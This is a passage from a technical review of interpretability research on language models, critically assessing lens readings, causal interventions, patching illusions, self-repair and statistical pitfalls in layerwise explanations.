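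Li's pairs came from the same layer, where the two SAEs describe the same state. Direction is less reliable for matching features between layers, because a concept's direction can change with depth. Firing patterns and effects don't depend on a shared set of directions, so they are better evidence that features at two layers represent the same concept. Firing patterns alone are not enough, since features for "France" and "alcohol" could both fire on texts about champagne.

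Showing that the "France" features at layers 12 and 16 represent the same concept takes more than showing that removing the first weakens the second. Both should also be active on the same new prompts about France and inactive on prompts about prosecco, and removing either should change the model's answer in nearly the same way. The effects of removing them will probably still differ somewhat, because layers 13 to 16 can also use the earlier feature for other purposes.

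A lineage in which the concept changes cannot meet this standard. If a feature for French wine gives rise to one for France, the two should be active on different texts and have different effects. The researcher can still show that the first feature helps to produce the second, but having similar directions is neither necessary nor sufficient for one feature to help produce another.

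## The view that layerwise stories are made up after the fact

Refinement, ordered stages and feature lineages are rival accounts of what happens between layers, but all three assume that readings from successive layers reflect a definite process. Sceptics of this assumption argue that a researcher with thousands of readings to choose from, a flexible method and a good idea of how a person would reason can construct a plausible layerwise story whether or not the model works that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, makes the most general version of this argument.

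### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested each small volume of the salmon's brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so in some volumes the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations by chance.

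Layerwise readings offer the same opportunity. Suppose a researcher tests all three hundred or so states from the champagne prompt for a property that the model doesn't represent, and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time. On average, about 15 states will pass. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the false positives will tend to come in runs, which look just like a concept that persists for several layers.

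A stricter threshold fixes this particular error. The paper focuses more on effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a network with random weights. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and it cites examples from probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal methods. If a method returns an explanation whether or not the mechanism exists, the explanation isn't evidence for the mechanism, though it may still be correct for a trained model.

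### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the real one, such as what the output would be if "France" were missing at layer 16. In simplified notation, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(A(q), Aₑ(q))]

where A(q) is the network's true answer to question q, Aₑ(q) is the answer that e predicts, D measures the difference, and E is the average over questions. Researchers choose the questions, the measure and the kinds of explanation they will consider, often without saying so. The paper then distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

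Estimation error comes from limited data and arbitrary choices, including running multiple tests without correcting for them. A lens fitted on different passages might show "France" at layer 18 instead of layer 12, and a researcher who fitted only one lens would not see the discrepancy.

With misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high L(e). This can happen with a lens when the middle layers represent something that no single token describes, and the column of words doesn't show how much it leaves out.

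Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. "France" may lead to "Paris", or "champagne" may produce "France" and "Paris" separately. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda suggests that the state might instead contain a general "Frenchness" that combines with a "capital city" direction to give "Paris", with no separate step for finding the country. All three explanations would put "France" and "Paris" among the readings.

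The last failure mode is measuring something other than what is claimed. For example, a paper might report a probe's accuracy at detecting France as evidence that the model computes "Paris" from "France". Testing more prompts would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but not better evidence for the claim.

Standard statistical methods can handle estimation error, and comparing results with null models exposes many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

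### Two routes to one answer

The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. It mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that only read a model's states, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, in which several pathways could each produce the same output on their own. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and researchers can address it by intervening in more ways.

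The paper's smallest example of overdetermination has an input X, which is 0 or 1, two internal nodes that copy it, and an output that is 1 if either node is:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

Suppose a model answers "Paris" exactly when the prompt mentions champagne, and it has two routes to that answer, one through "France" and one directly from champagne to Paris. A researcher who sets the direct route to zero finds that the model's answers don't change, and concludes that it goes through France. Another researcher sets the France route to zero, gets the same result, and concludes that France plays no part. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly and are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation.

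Setting A to 1 on a prompt that doesn't mention champagne does help, because the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B would not produce. The matching test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving the correct account that the model has both routes. But this example is easy because we know the routes in advance. In a large model, a route may operate only in some contexts, and researchers may not know which interventions would separate it from the others.

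### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by labeling its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

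They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that represented its variables. They tested the chosen neurons with an interchange intervention, which replaces their activations with those from another input and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 sets of neurons and labels that passed every time, not counting redundant ones, and each algorithm had at least one such set.

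Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

However, many of these explanations differ very little. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, one neuron can be read either as an OR of two earlier neurons or as a copy of the first. The first computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR (1 only when both are 0). Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is also 1, so the two readings agree on every input the network can receive. In the same network, only four of 56 candidate algorithms fit, and two of those use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. One of the gates could be in either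 of two neurons, but both are in the same layer, so the choice wouldn't affect a layerwise story.

The counts therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but the tests still failed to single one out. It is unclear whether the problem is better or worse in large models. Bigger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, and language models learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

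### Maps that can fit anything

The interchange test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more complicated system. Its supporters hoped it would prevent invented explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories that are "completely divorced from the internal workings of the model" and offers the theory as a common language for interpretability.

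In a language model, a variable such as "country" probably doesn't have its own neurons, so researchers first translate the state h into new coordinates, z = φ(h). They exchange the coordinates assigned to the variable, then translate back with φ⁻¹. The theory requires φ to be reversible, but it doesn't require φ to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible map, almost any algorithm passes the test on almost any network.

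Their theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as text strings are;
- no two inputs produce the same state at any layer;
- at every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each state identifies its input, so the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After an exchange, the new coordinates combine parts of two inputs. They need not correspond to any state the network normally reaches, so φ⁻¹ can be chosen to map them to a state that produces the algorithm's output. The test then succeeds because of what the map computes, even if the network does not use the algorithm.

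Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such maps in practice. They used a small network that took two pairs of items and judged whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables for whether each pair matched were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests where the network makes each comparison. With a flexible non-linear map, the variables were almost perfectly recoverable in every layer, so the apparent location of the step depended on the map.

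They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps reached 100% on the interchange test even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned something specific to the training names. For the network that compared pairs, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their non-linear map. A map that exists in theory may be hard to learn, and testing on new names or new countries is an easy way to detect one that has memorised its examples.

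Most layerwise studies are less exposed to this problem because they use linear maps. If φ is a rotation, the interchange reduces to

h′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the states from the two inputs and P projects onto a fixed set of directions. The edit treats every input in the same way, so it can't look up which input it has received and supply the right answer. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training. Non-linear maps with eight layers succeeded almost perfectly from the start.

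This makes linear maps the safer choice, but it doesn't show that models store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues say their results intuitively favour linear representations, but they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. If a concept is stored non-linearly in early layers and linearly in later ones, a linear method will detect it only in the later layers. Linear maps don't rule out overdetermination either, so even if one matched "France" perfectly, the model could still have a second route to "Paris".

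In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata suggests that researchers may not need such maps because individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an older image network became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design. If language models are similar, researchers would have fewer arbitrary choices to make. But Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations when they worked directly with networks' neurons, so readable neurons would not guarantee a unique explanation.

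### How selection makes stories neat

A layerwise story can look convincing even with a fixed, simple lens if the researcher chooses what to show. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a sensible sequence of words by accident. A researcher who tries 20 prompts has an 88% chance of finding at least one, and a reader who sees only that prompt can't tell how many others failed.

Choosing the best layer has a similar effect. An uninformative probe tested on 100 two-option examples will usually score within about five points of 50%, but the best score from 34 independent layers would average about 60%. Real layers are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but a researcher who picks the best layer and reports its accuracy on the same examples will still overstate the result.

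Readers can also choose which of the top-ranked tokens at each layer to count. On the champagne prompt, "wine", "Europe", "French" and "Reims" could all pass for a step toward "Paris", and unrelated tokens are easy to dismiss as noise. Some lenses now do part of this filtering automatically. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, the J++ lens, that mostly discards groups of states that give poor readings and then filters out "spurious readout tokens". They report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably. Filtering is reasonable if the same rule applies to every prompt and to the controls. But the filter would tidy up accidental sequences too, so a cleaner display is not itself evidence that the computation is orderly.

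Selection matters less when the researcher chooses examples by one measure and tests them by another. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two colleagues noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in J-lens readings of ambiguous sentences. They then picked prompts where these tokens were prominent, so the prompts can't show how common the pattern is, but they didn't pick them for the effect of an intervention. When they pushed the model's state away from these tokens, it recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often, over 50 completions per prompt. Nanda notes that the completions printed in the *review* were hand-picked, and he considers the result preliminary because steering can simply disrupt a model.

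### Do explanations need to be unique?

One reply to the sceptics is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this comparison and accept that an explanation may be good enough for some purposes if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it.

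A layerwise story can be tested by its predictions. If the France story predicts which edits will change "Paris" to "Rome" on new prompts, it is useful even if another description predicts them equally well. But two explanations that fit every past test may predict different results on the next one, and safety researchers often care about unusual situations that nobody has tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also values practical usefulness but insists on comparing explanations with random ones, since an explanation can seem to help when a random one would have helped as much. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

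The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved in this practical direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress empirically. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

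Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but does not concede that layerwise stories are invented. Much of the motivation for the update is practical, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate internal states into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, although the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These investigations still make causal claims, so giving up on a complete account doesn't avoid the sceptics' objections.

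Nanda also gives a reason to expect real intermediate steps. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in sequence within one forward pass, a model has to compute 7 before doubling it. The residual stream is the only channel from one layer to the next at a given position, so if different layers do the two steps, the stream has to contain the 7. Nanda adds that a result many later components can use is likely to have a consistent direction, since they all have to read it.

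This is a strong argument that a model which computes in steps must store intermediate results, but it doesn't show that the model computes any particular answer in steps, or that a word from a lens is one of those results. In Nanda's own example of factual recall, a model looks up many facts associated with the name "Michael Jordan", including "basketball" and "Chicago", before later words determine which are needed. Given a prompt about his sport, both words could appear in the middle layers, but only "basketball" would be a step toward the answer.

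The champagne case is harder because "France" and "Paris" are closely related. When Nanda and colleagues tested two-step facts in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate answer worked better in the middle layers, as the layerwise story predicts. Nanda suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be linearly related. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested on questions whose intermediate and final answers are less alike.

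## Whether the model uses what the readings show

A lens can find "France" in a model's middle layers even if no later layer uses it. To see why, write Hₗ for the states at all token positions after layer l. The remaining layers compute the output from these states and nothing else, so

p = Rₗ(Hₗ)

where p is the model's output distribution and Rₗ is the rest of the network. A decoder with no restrictions could be Rₗ itself. It would read the model's answer perfectly at every layer, including layer 0, where the states hold only the input tokens, and its accuracy curve would be a flat line. The champagne prompt fixes the answer "Paris" before the first layer runs, much as an equation fixes its solution before anyone solves it.

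Lens curves rise because lenses are simple maps. Their accuracy mostly measures how easily such a map can extract the answer, not how much of the answer the states contain. The exception is information that attention moves between positions. A lens reads one position at a time, and at the final "is" the layer-0 state contains no information about champagne, so no decoder could get "Paris" at that position until attention has brought information from earlier ones. A rising curve at one position can therefore mean that new information has arrived, that existing information has become easier to read, or both.

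Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, with a small neural network trained to correct the state before the unembedding is applied. On arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =", the logit lens never ranked the right answer first at layer 18, but did so 69% of the time at layer 23. The trained network was right 88% of the time at layer 18 and 89% at layer 23. If the information was already there at layer 18, the logit lens's steep rise in accuracy reflects only a change in the information's format.

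But a flexible decoder can work out part of the answer itself. On geography prompts, the trained network reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60% of them correctly. Billa interprets the gap between the two decoders as a sign that the model already holds the concept in a nonlinear form. The gap could also mean that the trained network has worked out an answer that the model hasn't. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers have to change the state and see what the model does.

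### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They defined the influence of a direction v on a function f of the state as

σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))]

where r(h, v) is the state h with its component along v replaced by the average value of that component. This removes whatever v carried about the particular input. They searched for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Finally they erased each direction from the model's own states, at all positions at once, and measured how much the model's output changed.

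At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, so the lens was not relying on features that the model doesn't use. But erasing even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model also uses information that the lens largely does not.

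The lens and the model can depend on the same direction in different ways, so a second experiment tested whether changing the state along a direction affects their outputs similarly. In Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's. Their measure amounts to a correlation across the vocabulary, weighted toward tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The agreement grew with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some of this growth is inevitable, because later layers have fewer layers after them that could process the change differently from the lens.

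These results are good evidence that the tuned lens depends on parts of the state that the model uses. But they are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that a particular reading, such as "France" before "Paris", contributes to the answer on a given prompt.

Other ways of reading a state can understate what the model uses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the states for words like "bank" in contexts about rivers and money. In three models, the cosine distance between the two states peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, while the predictions diverged most in the last layers. Exchanging the late states still changed the output, so the distinction had not disappeared. However, this patching result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing the whole state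 after the last layer always transfers the prediction at that position, whatever the state contains.

### Which lens finds the best layer for an intervention

If a lens shows what the model uses, it should also show where changing the state will change the answer. Billa tested this by steering. For each task, Billa chose a target answer, such as "November" for sequences of months, and computed the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average on the others:

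dₗ = mean(hₗ, target prompts) − mean(hₗ, other prompts)

Adding dₗ to the state on the other prompts should raise the probability of the target. Billa tried all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one for steering on each task, then compared it with the layer where each lens was most accurate. The percentages below give the steering effect at the layer where the lens was most accurate as a share of the effect at the best layer.

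| Task | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens found the best layer, or one practically as good, for four of the five tasks. The tuned lens did so only for geography, although it predicts a model's output better.

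Billa's explanation begins with what steering does. If C(h) = U · norm(h) is the model's final readout and it is roughly linear, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering works when C(d) gives the target a high score. The logit lens applies the same C to the middle layers. The tuned lens first applies its trained map, which also captures what usually follows from a state. A trace of "Wednesday" might lead it to report "Thursday", for example, but the model's later layers won't necessarily convert an injected vector in the same way.

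This approximation leaves out the layers between the edit and the output, so it should be most accurate near the top of the network. The best layers were all between 22 and 24, where adding a vector comes close to writing the answer directly. The experiment therefore favours the logit lens and gives little evidence about where the model computes with a concept. Some of the steering vectors also rest on very few examples, with three prompts for the target answer in analogies, four in word transformations and ten in sequences. Of the two tasks with more than fifty target prompts, arithmetic and geography, each lens did better on one.

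Billa's larger comparison covered 24 two-answer concepts in five models. The logit lens's highest accuracy for a concept predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detected and steering never affected. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but still above 0.8 in the other three.

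Probe accuracy was a much worse guide to where steering would work. A trained probe identified the target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. This shows only that adding this particular vector in the early layers doesn't push the later layers toward the target. It doesn't show that the model ignores the information in its early states, since it has no other source for its answer.

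A comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports the same conclusion. The J-lens predicts Claude's output less well than the logit lens and tuned lens do, but on two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing a direction from either of the other lenses. J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on the output, so this large change is partly a result of how the lens works. A stricter test is whether an edit produces a specific, predictable new answer.

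### Readable but not used

Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave Claude a Spanish passage and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

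With the exchange, Claude labeled the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. A lens display alone would have supported the same explanation in every task, but the answer depended on the displayed word in only two of them.

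Claude must represent Spanish in some other form to continue the passage. The edit covered only the question, so Claude could still use the unedited states of the passage. The experiment therefore shows only that continuing the text doesn't require the label "Spanish" at the question's tokens. Claude may still use the label when writing Spanish.

A task can also depend on information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length somehow, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to sixties moved one answer from 46 to 65. The same edit had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

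In another experiment, a word's role changed with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it. For one about croissants and the Louvre, they asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction early in the middle band hardly affected Claude's ability to say "France" when asked for the country described, but made Claude about five times as likely to say it when asked for a different one. Removing it near the end of the band made "France" less likely in both cases. The early representation seems to help Claude avoid the word, while the late one helps Claude say it. An auditor who assumed that "France" in the readings always pushes the model toward saying "France" would misread the early layers.

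### Do multilingual models pass through English?

Many people have claimed that language models think in English and translate at the end. Researchers have examined this claim with readings, patches and edits, so it is a good example of how much each kind of evidence can add.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) began with logit lens readings of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" ("flower"). The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens.

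In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the word had noticeable probability. The probability of the English version then rose sharply and fell again, while that of the Chinese version grew slowly, then jumped in the last five layers. The same happened when the model had to fill in a missing word, in all three sizes of Llama 2. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English.

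Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would have learned to turn any English stage into the final Chinese output. They proposed that the middle layers use an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than concluding that the model translates everything into English. A lens can only output tokens, so it would show "flower" under either explanation.

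In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda raises a simpler possibility about similar readings in Claude. A token's score is the product of the length of its row in the unembedding, the length of the state and the cosine between them:

score = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ

English tokens may have longer rows because they are more common. Suppose a state points equally toward the English and Chinese words for "flower", but the English row is 20% longer. If the Chinese word scores 10, the English word scores 12, which makes it about seven times (e²) as probable. Row length could therefore explain why English outranks Chinese, though not why the lens shows "flower" instead of "table". Comparing cosines instead of scores would remove the effect. Nanda nonetheless thinks that, on balance, Anthropic's evidence suggests Claude represents things in English by default.

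In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching rather than readings. They ran Llama 2 7B on two prompts, one for translating "book" from German into Italian and the other for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the model still gave "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it gave "lemon" in Italian, and after that it gave "book" in Italian.

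So the last position acquires the output language a few layers before the word. This result doesn't depend on a lens, and it held on average over 200 pairs of prompts. It is evidence for ordered steps in this task, but the order may differ in other tasks. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts in several languages.

Dumas and colleagues then asked whether a concept's representation is tied to one language. They took the states for a word such as "book" from translation prompts in different languages, averaged them and inserted the average into a new prompt. The model translated the average better than it translated the state from a single prompt, and it could also write a definition of the averaged concept. If each language had its own incompatible representation, the average would be expected to be a useless mixture. The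 main findings held in six other models.

This is strong evidence that the model uses something shared across languages. It doesn't settle whether the model converts every input into English, because a model that did would also produce states that could be averaged. The improvement may come partly from reduced ambiguity, since a word with two meanings in one language often has a translation with only one of them.

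In 2025 Schut and colleagues reported that steering multilingual models works better with vectors computed from English text, even when the input and output are in another language. This suggests that the models represent concepts in English rather than in a language-neutral space. But the English vectors may work better only because they contain less noise, since models trained mostly on English may represent concepts more cleanly in that language.

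Anthropic's experiment came closest to a direct test. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In Nanda's replication on Qwen, the multilingual tests worked for both readings and interventions.

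The edit shows that the model uses what the J-lens labels "big", but some algebra shows why it can't establish that this thing is English. Exchanging the state's coordinates along two directions v₁ and v₂ changes the state to

h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the original coordinates. Nanda expects that words for the same thing in different languages share most of their direction and differ mainly by a vector for the language. If so, the direction for "big" is roughly b + e and the one for "long" is roughly g + e, where b and g stand for the concepts and e for English. The difference between them is g − b. The English part cancels, and the edit changes only the concept.

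A better test would change e and keep the concept the same. Another would use a distinction that English lacks, such as the one between informal "you" (German "du", French "tu") and formal "you" ("Sie", "vous"). A model that really passed through the English word would lose this distinction when translating between German and French, unless it recovered the formality from the rest of the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe three features in Claude's MLPs that suggest how the last step might work. One responds to the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and writes the beginning of "eau". This fits the patching results, which also suggest that the model combines a concept with an output language. Together, the evidence supports a shared concept that the model later puts into words. The claim that this concept is specifically English depends much more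 on readings, which can only show it as some token.

### When removing a component changes nothing

A model that normally uses "France" to reach "Paris" may still answer "Paris" after researchers remove "France". In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred even in models trained without dropout.

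The effect makes two natural measures of a layer's importance disagree. Suppose an attention layer directly adds 2 points to the score of "Paris". After researchers remove it, later layers might add 1.4 points more than before, so the score falls by only 0.6. The 2 points measure what the layer contributed directly in the normal run, while the 0.6 measures how much the final score depended on it.

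Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same kind of self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes overshot the original score. They traced it partly to small groups of neurons and partly to the model's final normalisation.

Normalisation divides the state by its size, so removing one part of a state enlarges the rest. Suppose that a component supplies 5 of the 50 points that "Paris" scores, makes up 19% of the state's squared length and is perpendicular to everything else. Without it, the state is √0.81 = 0.9 times as long, so the other 45 points become 45/0.9 = 50 and the score doesn't change. A researcher running an ablation study would conclude that the component is irrelevant, even though no later layer has responded to its loss.

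Researchers can partly control for self-repair by fixing later parts of the computation at their original values. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a part along a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another item's put the new item among Claude's top five outputs in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%. That 5% fell to zero when the researchers also kept the remainder from changing the relevant J-lens coordinates in later layers, so the remainder had affected the output only by causing later layers to write the item along J-lens directions again.

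### When a patch works by an unused route

Interventions can also make a direction look more important than it is. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described how patching a subspace can produce exactly the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem:

n₁ = x,  n₂ = 0,  n₃ = x,  y = 2n₂ + n₃

The output y equals the input x, and the information travels through n₃. The output ignores n₁, and n₂ would affect the output but is never active. Now suppose that a researcher patches only the direction halfway between n₁ and n₂, using the state from another input x′. Both neurons change by half of x′ − x, so the output becomes

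y = 2 · ½(x′ − x) + x = x′

The patch works perfectly, but it does so by taking the information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output and sending it through one that is normally inactive. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network stores x along that direction. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, on a task about names and in factual recall. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction makes a patch succeed, because such routes can make it succeed just as real ones do.

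Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. The three-neuron network bears them out. The direction of n₃, which really does carry the information, is the sum of two perpendicular directions:

(0, 0, 1) = (⅓, −⅓, ⅔) + (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

The first direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output, because 2 · (−⅓) + ⅔ = 0. The second affects the output but never varies, because −x/3 + x/3 = 0. So the correct explanation also combines a direction that has no effect with one that never varies. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

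The reply shows that geometry alone can't separate a real route from an artificial one. In the small network, we can tell them apart because we know that n₂ is a separate neuron that never fires. Such facts are harder to establish in the residual stream, which has no built-in axes. Checking whether edited states resemble ones the model reaches naturally helps but isn't decisive, because patching n₃ alone makes it differ from n₁, which never happens in normal use.

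The J-lens exchanges are less exposed to this problem than patches along trained directions, because the researchers fixed the lens beforehand using ordinary text. But the lens favours directions that affect the output, and some of those might normally be inactive. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in 192 trials, such as replacing "France" with "China" before asking for the capital, and the answer changed as predicted in 76. The exchanges worked best when the original concept was already strongly present in the state, which suggests that they did not rely on inactive directions. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, the most strongly represented group, and in none for numbers, the weakest.

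The size of each edit is proportional to c₁ − c₂, so a concept that is barely present produces a very small edit. Doubling the edits raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. The original strength of a concept would therefore affect the results even if the exchanges were opening silent routes. Repeating the experiment with edits of equal size for every concept would show whether a strong reading identifies the concepts that the model is using.

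## Whether the trends beat chance and random networks

Editing the state a researcher reads can show that the model uses it, but not that a smooth trend across layers reflects refinement. The state is a running sum, which approaches its final value whatever the layers add.

### Convergence without refinement

Suppose that each of L layers adds a vector of length s to the residual stream, and that these vectors point in unrelated random directions. No layer responds to what the others wrote, so nothing is being refined. The state after l layers and the final state are

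hₗ = u₁ + … + uₗ and h_L = u₁ + … + u_L

Unrelated vectors with thousands of components are almost perpendicular. For two random vectors of 2,560 numbers, the cosine is typically about 0.02 in size. The products between different updates therefore nearly vanish, which leaves hₗ · h_L ≈ ls², ‖hₗ‖ ≈ s√l and ‖h_L‖ ≈ s√L. The expected cosine is

cos(hₗ, h_L) ≈ ls² / (s√l · s√L) = √(l/L)

With 12 layers, this gives 0.50 at layer 3, 0.71 at layer 6 and 0.87 at layer 9. The curve rises quickly and then flattens, so a researcher could easily describe it as a rough idea that forms early and is refined later.

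Other popular measurements behave the same way. The cosine between the states after layers l and l+1 is √(l/(l+1)), which grows from 0.71 between layers 1 and 2 to 0.96 between layers 11 and 12, so the state seems to settle. Each update also points toward the final state. The cosine between the update at layer 7 and the total change from layer 6 to the final state is 1/√6, or about 0.41, only because that total includes the update.

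The curve changes shape if the updates differ in size. When each update is 20% longer than the one before, the cosine with the final state is only 0.32 at layer 6 and 0.57 at layer 9. The steep rise near the end comes entirely from the lengths of the updates here, though it could be mistaken for a late stage in which the concept forms.

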